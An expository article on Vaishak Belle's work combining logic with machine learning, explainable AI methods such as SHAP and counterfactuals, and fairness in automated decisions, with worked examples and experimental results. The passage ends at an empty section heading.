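# Vaishak Belle on explainable AI, logic-based learning and machine learning ethics

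## Vaishak Belle and his work on combining logic with machine learning

Vaishak Belle is a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh who works on combining symbolic logic with machine learning. The university's *Vaishak Belle* page lists him as Reader in Logic and Learning in the School of Informatics and Director of Research and Innovation at the Bayes Centre, the university's hub for data science and AI. He is also a faculty fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The university's *Dr Vaishak Belle* profile lists earlier periods in Leuven, Toronto, Aachen and Trento. His research includes probabilistic reasoning, rule learning, explainable AI and the ethics of automated decisions. Belle (2025) announced a position paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for a 2026 conference, that argues for combining logic and machine learning.

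### What logic and learning each do well

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements or rules and draws conclusions from them by logical inference. The idea goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who proposed writing down what a machine needs to know in a formal language and using a general-purpose procedure to derive the consequences. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, illustrates the appeal with a small social network. From the facts that Alice smokes and that she and Bob are friends, and the rule that friends of smokers smoke, a system can infer that Bob smokes without anyone entering that fact. The same rule applies to every other pair of friends, including people not yet named. A person can read the rule, see why the conclusion follows and correct the system by editing one line. Logic can also represent some kinds of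 incomplete knowledge, such as the fact that either Alice or Carol smokes, without specifying which.

The rule is false as stated. Many smokers have friends who don't smoke, and classical logic can't express that a rule holds four times out of five. Belle gives other examples of this problem: thermometer readings contain errors, smoking makes cancer more likely but not certain, and people who write rules leave out causes they haven't thought of. There is also a computational problem. In full first-order logic, which includes "for all" and "there exists", no procedure can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements.

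Machine learning is strong roughly where logic is weak. It finds patterns in large amounts of noisy data, such as images and text, without anyone having to spell them out. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who argues that handcrafted programs worked in laboratory worlds of identically painted blocks but did not scale up to real scenes with changing light and complicated shapes. Belle grants that learned models have transformed vision and language. But he objects that they mostly treat each case as independent of the others, even though employees have employers and genes act on one another, and that a person cannot read off from a trained network what it has learned. He also argues that nobody can test a machine for deduction without first defining deduction, and that logic supplies the definition. That seems right, but it only supports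 using logic to test machines and does not show that a machine must contain logic to pass.

Neuro-symbolic AI systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and reasoning. Belle's case for them gives logic and probability different roles, which *Logic, Probability and Action* (Belle, 2020) explains in terms of possible worlds. Logic specifies what must hold in every possible world, and probability specifies how much weight each world deserves. For example, if Ann is Tom's sibling, then Tom is Ann's sibling in every world, but one sibling's smoking might influence the other in only 80% of them.

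### Weighted model counting

Weighted model counting computes a probability by adding up the weights of all the situations in which a logical formula is true. Much of Belle's work builds on this method, which he did not invent.

Suppose a lender has one rule, "approved implies income verified". Without the rule, approval has weight 0.6 and non-approval 0.4, while verified income has weight 0.7 and unverified income 0.3. The two statements can each be true or false, so there are four possible situations, and the weight of each situation is the product of its two weights.

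| Approved | Income verified | Weight | Does the rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Yes |

The weights of the permitted situations sum to 0.82. Approval is true in only one of them, so the probability of approval given the rule is 0.42/0.82, or about 0.51. This is lower than the original 0.6 because the rule excludes a situation in which the lender approved the loan. Evidence also excludes situations. If the applicant's income is verified, only the situations weighing 0.42 and 0.28 remain, and the probability of approval returns to 0.42/0.70, or 0.6. In general, the probability of a query given some evidence is the total weight of the situations that satisfy the rules, the evidence and the query, divided by the total weight of those that satisfy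 the rules and the evidence.

Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck (2015), in *Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration*, attribute the method's popularity to its clean separation of the logical part from the numerical part. Programmers can reuse the highly developed software that checks whether a logical formula can be true, and researchers have reduced many other probabilistic formalisms, including Bayesian networks, to the same sum. But the number of situations doubles with every added statement, so thirty statements give more than a billion. Some solvers avoid listing every situation by first compiling the formula into a circuit on which the sum is quick to compute. Learned circuits of this kind are examples of tractable models, which Belle has also used for questions of moral blame.

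### From true-or-false statements to real numbers

In the lender's example, income is either verified or not. Counting cannot handle a rule such as "approved implies income above £20,000", because income can take any value in a range, which leaves no separate situations to count. The 2015 paper solves this by replacing part of the sum with an integral, which gives "weighted model integration" its name. The method relies on satisfiability modulo theories, a technique for checking formulas that mix true-or-false statements with arithmetic conditions.

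The procedure first replaces each arithmetic condition with a true-or-false placeholder. A solver then finds the combinations of truth values that satisfy the resulting formula. For each combination, the program puts the arithmetic back, integrates the weight over the range of numbers the conditions describe, and adds the result to a total.

Belle and colleagues work through the formula "p is true, or x lies between 0 and 10", where p is a true-or-false statement and x is a number. The weights confine x to that range whether or not p is true. When p is true, the weight is a constant 0.1, so x is uniformly distributed. When p is false, the weight is 2x, so larger values are more likely. Integrating from 0 to 10 gives 1 when p is true and 100 when p is false, for a total of 101. The integral of 2x from 0 to 3 is 9, so if p is false, the probability that x is at most 3 is 9/100. Under a uniform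 weight it would be 30/100.

They also tried the method on 2012 traffic records for English motorways, focusing on the junctions around Heathrow airport. An imagined commuter wants to know whether three stretches of road will take her less than 1,000 seconds in total. The probability was 0.45 on a morning when the first stretch takes more than 300 seconds. It fell to 0.06 on a Friday when the first stretch takes more than 320 seconds, then rose to 0.23 when traffic on the third stretch was also reported to be moving at 95 km/h or more. The demonstration doesn't compare the method with any other, but it shows that the formalism can handle probability queries that combine sums, averages and inequalities using "and" and "or".

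In *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning*, Belle (2020) uses the result to argue against what he calls a "common misconception", that logic is for discrete properties and probability for continuous ones. He replies that a formula is a discrete string of symbols, but what it describes need not be discrete. For example, "x is greater than 5" is a short formula that is true of uncountably many numbers. His reply succeeds on the question of what logic can express.

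In weighted model integration, the integration is efficient when the weights are polynomials, so a bell curve has to be approximated by polynomial pieces before the "exact" calculation starts. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2019), in *Advanced SMT techniques for weighted model integration*, describe the original method as computationally very demanding because it must go through all the truth assignments one by one. They also point out that the shortcuts that speed up ordinary weighted model counting are hard to carry over. Their paper is one of several attempts at faster algorithms. Integration also does not resolve a mismatch between classical logic and neural networks. Neural networks learn by making small adjustments in the direction that reduces error, which requires functions that change smoothly, but a classical formula jumps straight from false to true. Belle concedes this, and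 much of neuro-symbolic research consists of ways around it.

### MultiplexNet: building a constraint into a network's output

Researchers usually train a neural network to satisfy a constraint, a logical condition on its output, by adding a penalty proportional to how badly the output violates it. Semantic loss computes this penalty by weighted model counting, while DL2 measures how far the output is from the nearest permitted value. Both methods encourage the network to satisfy the constraint but do not guarantee that it will, because the penalty competes with the goal of fitting the data. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021), which Belle co-wrote, argues that this makes penalties inadequate for a robot arm that must never exceed a certain speed.

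Their design changes the last layer of the network so that it cannot produce a forbidden output. An expert writes the constraint as a formula, which may include sums and inequalities over real numbers. Standard software rewrites the formula as alternatives joined by "or", each a set of conditions joined by "and". Each alternative then gets its own transformation, a small function that moves any number the network produces into the permitted region.

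Suppose the constraint is that x must be at least 2 or at most −2, and let g be a smooth function that never goes below zero. The first transformation applies g to the raw output and adds 2, so the result is never below 2. The second flips the sign of the raw output, applies g, negates the result and subtracts 2, so the result is never above −2. With the function the researchers used, a raw output of 0.5, which violates the constraint, becomes roughly 2.97 on the first branch and −2.47 on the second, both of which satisfy it. The network also learns a probability for each branch, so it can learn which side of the "or" to choose. Training uses these probabilities to average the error over the branches, which keeps the whole computation smooth.

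Hoernle and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, networks had to learn the shape of an artificial data set of six rectangular clusters from 100 to 1,000 examples. The constraint was that data could lie only within eight boxes. MultiplexNet fitted unseen data better than both a network without the constraint and a DL2 version at every sample size.

The second used images of handwritten digits in groups of four, arranged so that the first two digits add up to the two-digit number formed by the others. Given only that rule and no labels, the network identified the digits with 97.5% accuracy. Results depended heavily on the network's random starting point, so this figure is the average of the five best runs, chosen without looking at the labels.

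For the third they used CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. Maple and oak, for example, are both in the group for trees. The constraint required the network to assign nearly all its probability to a single group. The baselines were an ordinary image network, a purpose-built hierarchical version that predicts the group first and then the class, and DL2.

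| Method | Class accuracy (%) | Group accuracy (%) | Constraint satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.0 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| Hierarchical network | 71.2 | 84.7 | 100 |
| DL2 | 75.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4 | 85.4 | 100 |

MultiplexNet was only 1.4 points more accurate than the ordinary network on groups, and it was 0.6 points less accurate on classes. The main result is in the last column, where MultiplexNet satisfied the constraint every time. It still chose the wrong group for about one picture in seven. The constraint required the network to be confident in some group, but could not require that group to be the right one.

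*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), a survey of the field, places MultiplexNet among the methods that guarantee the constraints are satisfied and notes that it accepts a wider range of formulas. MultiplexNet's creators acknowledge two limits. Some knowledge is hard to formalise. For example, no one can write the fact that dogs have four legs as a condition on pixels, and a photograph may not show all the legs. The list of alternatives can also become very long. Twenty separate either/or choices that must all hold together expand into more than a million branches.

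### ToM-LM: handing questions about belief to a solver

MultiplexNet builds logic into the network. A later design uses the network to handle language and does the reasoning outside it. In *ToM-LM*, Tang and Belle (2024) applied this design to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. They tested it on puzzles from MindGames, a set about who knows what. In one puzzle, four people each draw a card face down, some cards may then be shown, and the question is whether Cara can now know that Conrad picked a red card.

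A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, first translates such a puzzle into a formal description. The description lists the basic facts (whether each person's card is red), which of them each person can see, and what has been announced publicly. The program SMCDEL, a model checker for the logic of knowledge, then computes the answer. With four cards there are sixteen possible deals. An announcement that somebody has a red card eliminates the deal with no red cards and leaves fifteen. If Cara has seen only Vasiliki's card, she does not know whether Conrad's card is red, because it is red in only some of the remaining deals that fit what she saw. Unlike an answer that comes straight from the language model, this one can be inspected at every step.

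Tang and Belle fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on 150 puzzles paired with their formal translations, then tested it on 200 others, half true and half false. They compared the full system with the same model in three simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Usable answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no fine-tuning | 99.5 | 58 |
| Translation and solver, no fine-tuning | 78 | 49 |
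| Direct answer, fine-tuned | 100 | 76 |
| Translation and solver, fine-tuned (ToM-LM) | 94.5 | 91 |

The second row shows that attaching a solver to a model that translated badly made results worse. The solver helped only after the model had practised the formal language. In the full system, 11 of the 200 translations would not run, and 7 ran but gave the wrong answer. Failures to run are obvious, but when a translation describes a different puzzle, the solver reasons correctly from it and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

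The model dates from 2023 and current ones are far stronger, so a score of 58% on a puzzle set from that period doesn't show what they can do unaided. The experiment was also narrow, since the solver handled true and false beliefs but not emotions or intentions, and the practice and test puzzles came from the same collection. The design still applies to newer models because a person can check the reasoning behind an answer line by line, provided the translation is right.

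### Learning the rules themselves

In both designs, a person supplies the logic, or at least the formal language. Inductive logic programming aims instead to learn readable rules from examples, but its traditional systems handle numbers poorly. In *Learning Explanatory Logical Rules in Non-Linear Domains*, Bueff and Belle (2024) used a neural network to extract rules with non-linear functions from data containing both categories and measurements, and called their findings preliminary. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) addresses the same problem with the type of solver used in weighted model integration.

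### When a network satisfies the rule with the wrong concepts

A constraint refers to concepts such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and in most neuro-symbolic systems the network has to learn which images those words apply to. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how this can go wrong. For example, if a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop whenever it should. It obeys the rule and scores perfectly, so more data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. But if the network is reused in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians.

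They call this a reasoning shortcut. The network fits the training data as well as any network could, but its concepts are not the intended ones. This can happen whenever several combinations of concepts lead to the same correct answer. In their cleanest example, the task is to tell whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 in the first two bits still gets every answer right. The researchers trained networks on every possible input using three well-known neuro-symbolic methods, including semantic loss, and all the near-perfect networks had learned a shortcut. Forcing the network to process each bit separately solved the problem on this task, but the same fix failed on a digit-addition task whose training data left out most of the pairs.

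They did not test MultiplexNet, and this failure was unlikely in its digit experiment. If a network reads every image of a given digit as the same digit, right or wrong, the sum 0 + 0 = 00 means it must read zero correctly. The remaining sums then allow only the correct reading or one in which every image is a zero. Since the network also had to reconstruct the images from its readings, the second would have produced large errors. Few rules outside arithmetic constrain their concepts this much. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), a companion paper, proves that in general the final answers alone cannot identify the correct concepts.

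Shortcuts did clear damage on real driving scenes. Marconato and colleagues trained a system that guarantees compliance with its safety rules to choose among actions such as stopping and turning left, based on 21 concepts. It scored 71.4 out of 100 on the actions but 39.4 on the concepts. When people also labelled the concepts in the training images, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Such labelling is expensive and reduces the saving in data that the rules were supposed to bring. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the problem, makes clear that researchers are still working out when shortcuts arise.

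## Explaining the decisions of a machine learning model

A bank that uses a random forest or a neural network has to extract explanations after training, because it cannot find the reasons for a decision in a set of rules, as it could with a logical system. Researchers call these post-hoc explanations. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) surveys the ways of producing them, mainly for people in industry and for data scientists who tend to use standard tools without knowing the alternatives.

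The survey covers models that classify cases or predict numbers from statistical associations in data. It leaves out causal models and systems that compose explanations in natural language. Belle and Papantonis name five groups who need explanations. Data scientists want to debug and improve a model, and business owners want to know whether it fits the firm's strategy. Risk analysts test its robustness before approving it. Regulators check its reliability and its effect on customers, while consumers want to know how the model reached a decision about them. An explanation that suits one group may be useless to another. For example, a table of forty weights can help with debugging, but it doesn't show a rejected applicant what to change.

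### Transparent and opaque models

Belle and Papantonis distinguish three levels of transparency, which a growing decision tree can illustrate. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in a decision. Suppose a bank's tree asks whether an applicant earns more than £20,000, then whether she has missed a payment. A loan officer can work through it in her head, so the tree has simulatability. If it grows to 2,000 questions, nobody can do that, but the tree still has decomposability because a person can break it into parts and explain each one. If the questions also combine features in complicated ways, the tree has only algorithmic transparency, which means a person can still understand the procedure that produces the output, but only through mathematical analysis.

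Belle and Papantonis acknowledge that the boundary between transparent and opaque models is not sharp. By convention, decision trees and linear regression count as transparent, and random forests and deep neural networks as opaque. A random forest trains many trees on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. This usually makes it more accurate than a single tree, which tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, but a person can no longer follow a single path to the prediction.

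### Jane's loan model

Much of the survey's practical advice comes through the story of Jane, a fictional data scientist who builds a model for approving loans. She tries several transparent models, finds their accuracy unsatisfactory and settles on a random forest, which she then has to explain to the bank's managers.

Jane starts with SHAP, a popular tool that scores how much each feature of an application pushed the model's output up or down in one decision. The managers then ask at what salary the decision would have changed. The SHAP scores don't show this, because they describe only the application as it stands, so Jane draws two plots. An individual conditional expectation plot shows how the output changes with salary when everything else about one applicant stays fixed, which reveals the threshold for that person. A partial dependence plot shows the average effect of salary across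 applicants, which can be misleading. For example, if a higher salary helps people with clean records but makes no difference to people who have missed payments, the averaged curve rises gently and matches neither group.

Next the managers find an application that the model rejected and the bank's experts would have accepted. Jane computes a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to a case that would have changed the model's decision. The applicant had missed one payment, and the model would have approved the loan if they had missed none. This explains the rejection, but Jane learns little from it about other applicants. To explain similar cases, she uses anchors, a method that finds a simple rule that holds for cases close to a given one. Here the rule is that the model approves applicants who earn over £20,000 and have missed no payments.

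The managers then discover that some noisy records got into the training data by accident. Jane uses deletion diagnostics, which measure how leaving out a record changes the model. She finds that removing the noisy records would not hurt performance, but she also finds some records that could shift the model's decisions significantly. The managers next want rules for the whole model, to check that it has not learned anything undesirable. Jane uses a method called inTrees to extract the most reliable rules from the forest's trees. One rule approves customers with an income above £20,000 and no missed payments, and it covers 80% of customers without an error. It does not cover the other 20%, whose decisions are probably the ones that most need explaining.

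All of these tools describe the model, not the world. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an influential early proposal for the method, points out that a statement about what would change a model's output requires no knowledge of causes. That makes counterfactuals easy to produce, but it can mislead an applicant who acts on one. If she takes a better-paid job to reach the salary threshold, she also becomes a new employee, and the model may reject her for that. The 2017 paper suggests calculating changes in income together with changes in career to keep the imagined case realistic. Belle and Papantonis end their survey by proposing that new explanation methods include causal analysis, as research on fairness already does. They do not work out how, and they note elsewhere that causal models often need careful experiments or an expert's knowledge.

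### How Shapley values work and how they mislead

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a group's winnings among its members. For a model, it is a feature's average contribution to a prediction, taken over all orders in which features can be added. With n features, the value of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

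The sum is over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is how much the average output changes when i is also known.

Suppose a loan model gives an approval score of 0.5 with neither income nor payment history, 0.7 with income alone, 0.6 with history alone and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average over the two possible orders, is 0.25. History adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.4.

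Correlated features can distort these attributions. Suppose the bank records both annual and monthly salary, and either one raises the score exactly as income did, but having both raises it no further. The formula now gives about 0.117 to each salary figure and 0.167 to payment history. Payment history now ranks first, although the bank has no new information about the applicant.

Approximation adds to the problem. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP usually cannot evaluate them all. It simplifies the calculation by, for example, treating the features as independent, which Belle and Papantonis call a strong assumption. To estimate the output when only income is known, a program may fill in the other features from other applicants' records, and so score an imaginary person with a salary of £15,000 and a mortgage of £2 million. The training data probably included no one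 like that, but the model's output for this person still enters the average. Belle and Papantonis add that SHAP cannot try every ordering of the features in practice, so the orderings it uses affect the result.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises the deeper objection that even exact Shapley values can give no importance to a feature that matters and some importance to one that doesn't. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) illustrate this with a model with two features, each 0 or 1. When the first feature is 1, the output is always 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second.

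In the case to explain, both features are 1. The average output over all four possible cases is 0.75, and learning the first feature raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. But if the second feature is already known, the average is 1.25, and learning the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel out, so the first feature scores 0 even though it alone determines the prediction. The second feature scores 0.25.

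*The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, attributes the problem to the choice of v, not to Shapley's formula. It proposes setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. With this change, the first feature in the example scores 1 and the second scores 0.

The example is correct, but it does not show that SHAP miscalculates. SHAP measures how far each feature moves the output from its average, and the second feature moves it when the first is unknown. The critics are asking a different question, which is what features guarantee the decision. That question seems better for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her, and a zero for the only feature that mattered would mislead her. A bank that wants to know what influences its model on average might still prefer the original scores.

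Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP's rankings with those of their own tool on eleven data sets, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a data set of iris flowers and zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. They also quote other researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its demonstrated effectiveness and to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Scientists can use other evidence to confirm a discovery, but a rejected loan applicant rarely gets a second check.

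### Whether to explain an opaque model or replace it

Where explanation is essential, Belle and Papantonis advise trying transparent models first. They suggest using an opaque model with several explanation methods if the transparent ones perform badly or become too complex to follow. Feature scores explain individual decisions, and a simplified copy of the model can show whether the same features matter overall. Local explanations show the effect of small changes, and plots show how predictions vary with a few chosen features. Belle and Papantonis recommend combining these methods because each gives only a partial picture, but they concede that there is no established way to do so.

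In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the second half of this advice for high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole. She argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones when the data form a table of meaningful features, as loan data do. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the models helped the team find problems in the data, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

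Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate.

Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant can't know whether hers is one of those cases. An explanation can also match the model's outputs without reflecting how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS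 may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

The disagreement is narrower than Rudin's title suggests. Both sides would try a transparent model first, and her proposed rule would forbid an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs equally well. They disagree about how often an opaque model is necessary and who has to prove that it is. Belle and Papantonis write that transparent models often sacrifice performance, and Jane gives them up after trying a few. Rudin has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her position by requiring whoever deploys an opaque model to show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

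Rudin has the better case on Jane's problem. Belle and Papantonis stipulate that Jane's transparent models fell short but give no accuracy figures for any of her models. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes newer interpretable models for credit lending that appear to avoid the trade-off. Jane's result also supports Rudin, since a single readable rule reproduced the forest's decisions for 80% of customers.

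Belle has since moved closer to Rudin's view. In *Model Transparency*, Papantonis and Belle cite her when they recommend Bayesian networks as an alternative to opaque models in high-stakes uses. These networks show the dependencies between variables in a diagram. Papantonis and Belle also concede that tractable models, which come from Belle's own field and compute probabilities quickly, are in effect opaque because a person cannot directly inspect the relationships between variables.

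### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies to explanations that imitate a model. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which is a single claim that anyone with access to the model can check. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (Papantonis and Belle, 2022) presents a method that guarantees correct counterfactuals for decision trees, random forests and classifiers based on Bayesian networks.

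The method treats each path through a decision tree as a product of conditions, each worth 1 if the case meets it and 0 if not, so exactly one path has the value 1. Optimisation software then looks for the smallest change to the conditions that gives a path to the opposite decision the value 1. In a forest, a majority of the trees must vote for the new decision. Extra constraints keep the answer consistent, so that a salary below £10,000 also counts as below £20,000. The answer is often a range of values rather than a single value.

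Users can also hold some features fixed and ask for a different counterfactual. Papantonis and Belle trained a decision tree on COMPAS data and examined a 33-year-old white man with a low risk score. The first counterfactual, which looked innocuous, was that he would have scored high with any juvenile felonies on his record. When they held the number of juvenile felonies at zero, the new counterfactual was that a woman with the same record would have scored high.

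They did the same with a random forest that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. The model predicted a pass for a white man with an admission test score of 34 and a grade average of 3. A test score below 19.25 would have changed that to a fail. When they required the score to stay above 25, the counterfactual changed his race to black and lowered his grade average to below 1.95. This led them to inspect the forest, where they found six paths to a pass for white men with averages below 3 and only one for black students.

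The COMPAS example reveals a bias in the tree they trained, which is not COMPAS, so it cannot settle the dispute between ProPublica and Rudin. The method can also require a lot of computation, because the number of constraints for a Bayesian network classifier grows exponentially in the worst case. Even a correct counterfactual is incomplete. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that a judge often has to weigh facts that are not in the data.

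### Whether explanations help people

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) tested explanations on 112 people in the United States. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers chose cases on which the model was right 75% of the time, to match people's accuracy without help. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of help. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, each person judged 16 cases and took a nine-question test on how the model worked.

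| Help shown | Accuracy before help (%) | Accuracy after help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70.5 | 77.9 |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| The same, plus the model's success rate for each answer | 77.6 | 79.9 |
| All of the above, plus SHAP explanations | 76.7 | 78.3 |

All four groups ended within two points of each other in accuracy, so explanations did not visibly improve it. Only the first two groups improved significantly, but the other two started higher and had less room to improve. Help mattered most when the person was unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy in the explanation group fell by about five points. The researchers suggest that these participants may have relied too much on the model or had too much information to process.

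Explanations did improve understanding. On the test, 64.3% of the explanation group could name the feature that most influenced the model in a particular case, and nobody in the other groups could. The explanation group was also better at predicting the model's output and at choosing which changes would reverse it. Some of this advantage may come from the study's design, because only this group had to pass a short quiz on reading the explanations to continue.

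The explanation group was no better at spotting the model's mistakes, which is what a person overseeing a model most needs to do. Only two questions tested this, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Papantonis and Belle report mixed results from other studies of whether explanations make models clearer. They also cite evidence that some data scientists use explanations to convince themselves that a model works, when they should use them to examine it.

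### Applying these methods to language models

The survey's methods mostly assume a model that turns a fixed list of features into one prediction. Some also work when a large language model does a similar job. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read an applicant's letter and approve or refuse the loan. Jane could change "one missed payment" to "no missed payments" in the letter and see whether the answer changes. She would not need access to the model's internals, but she might have to repeat the test because the same letter can produce different answers.

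Feature scores are harder to obtain because a letter of 300 words has more subsets of words than any computer could evaluate, and a letter with half its words missing is unlike the text the model normally processes. The 2026 comparison by Létoffé and colleagues did not test language models, but it found that SHAP and their alternative agreed least on images, where every pixel is a feature. With so many inputs, a ranking of features may depend heavily on which definition of importance the tool uses.

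When a language model writes a page of advice, there is no single decision to explain. Extracting rules from the network is also unpromising, because neural networks get harder to simplify as they gain layers, as Belle and Papantonis observe. No transparent model can write open-ended text as well as a language model, so their advice to try a transparent model first is of little use for this task. It still applies to the loan, which the bank can decide without a language model because it already has income and payment history in a table.

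A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but they may not match the computation that produced the answer. Jane can test them with a counterfactual. If the stated reason for a refusal is a missed payment, but the model still refuses after she removes the missed payment from the letter, the reason was at best incomplete.

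## Fairness, blame and accountability

An applicant can learn from an explanation why a model refused her loan and still not know whether the refusal was fair, or who should be held accountable for it if it was not. Belle (2022) argues in *Tractable Probabilistic Models for Ethical AI* that machines which act among people need formal notions of belief, intention and cause to deal with such questions, and must also acquire the relevant knowledge from data.

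### The case for machines that reason about their actions

Learned models affect people, whether by denying a loan or by driving a car into a pedestrian. Belle agrees that people must be involved, but argues that handing them the critical decisions is not enough, because they may not recognise a decision as critical until its consequences appear, when it can be too late to intervene. The machine therefore has to examine its possible actions before it acts, and it should be able to report which beliefs and observations led to its choice.

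An ethical machine needs some representation of what it believes, what it intends and what its actions cause. Logicians have formalised all of these, but their theories largely don't explain where a machine would get its facts, and reasoning with them can be slow. Machine learning gets knowledge from data, but Belle says its mainstream methods only classify single cases. He concludes that an ethical machine needs both logic and machine learning.

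The premise about classification is out of date, since AI agents built on language models now carry out long series of actions. The case for explicit representation still holds, because nobody can simply read such an agent's beliefs and aims from its network. The step about critical decisions is weaker, because a machine that reasons explicitly will also miss any danger that its model leaves out.

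Belle proposes combining the two in tractable models, which programs can learn from data and constrain with logical rules. One kind is the sum-product network. In its simplest form, it divides people into clusters, multiplies probabilities within each cluster and averages over the clusters. Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to a cluster in which 80% have a high salary and 40% are women. In the other half, 20% have a high salary and 60% are women. Women with a high salary therefore make up 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.22 of all applicants. Women make up half of all applicants, so 44% of them have a high salary. The same calculation gives 56% for men. Larger networks repeat these steps in many layers, and query time grows only in proportion to the network's size.

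### Deciding what counts as fair

Withholding an applicant's sex is the simplest way to try to make a lending model fair, but it often fails because other facts about her, such as her salary, carry some of the same information. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a stricter standard. A decision meets it if it would have been the same had the applicant's sex been different, along with everything her sex influenced.

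Suppose Maya earns £24,000 and a bank's model approves anyone who earns at least £25,000. Changing "female" to "male" on her form makes no difference, because the model ignores sex. But suppose that being a woman lowers pay in her job by £2,000. As a man, Maya would have earned £26,000 and got the loan, so the refusal is counterfactually unfair. Varley and Belle (2019), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*, give the condition in this form:

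P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a, X = x)

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction, A is sex, a is Maya's actual sex, a′ is the other sex, and X is everything else on her form. The arrow means setting A to a value and letting the effects of that change follow. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, this condition changes one chosen attribute and requires the decision to stay the same. The result depends on a causal model that nobody can check by observing Maya as a man. If the pay gap had some other cause, she would still have earned £24,000 and the refusal would satisfy the condition.

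Other standards compare groups, and they can conflict. The dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest, was partly about such a conflict. ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was more likely to rate black defendants high-risk than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

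A high-risk rating can carry the same chance of reoffending in two groups even though people who don't reoffend are more likely to be rated high-risk in one group than in the other. Suppose each group has 100 people, and in both groups half of those rated high-risk reoffend and a tenth of those rated low-risk do. If the tool rates 60 people high-risk in the first group, 30 of the 66 who don't reoffend have a high-risk rating, or 45%. If it rates only 20 people high-risk in the second group, the figure is 10 out of 82, or 12%. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues write in *ProbLog4Fairness* that fairness definitions can be incompatible even when each is arguably desirable. Someone has to choose a definition before any of Belle's methods can be applied.

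### Removing the influence of sex or race from data

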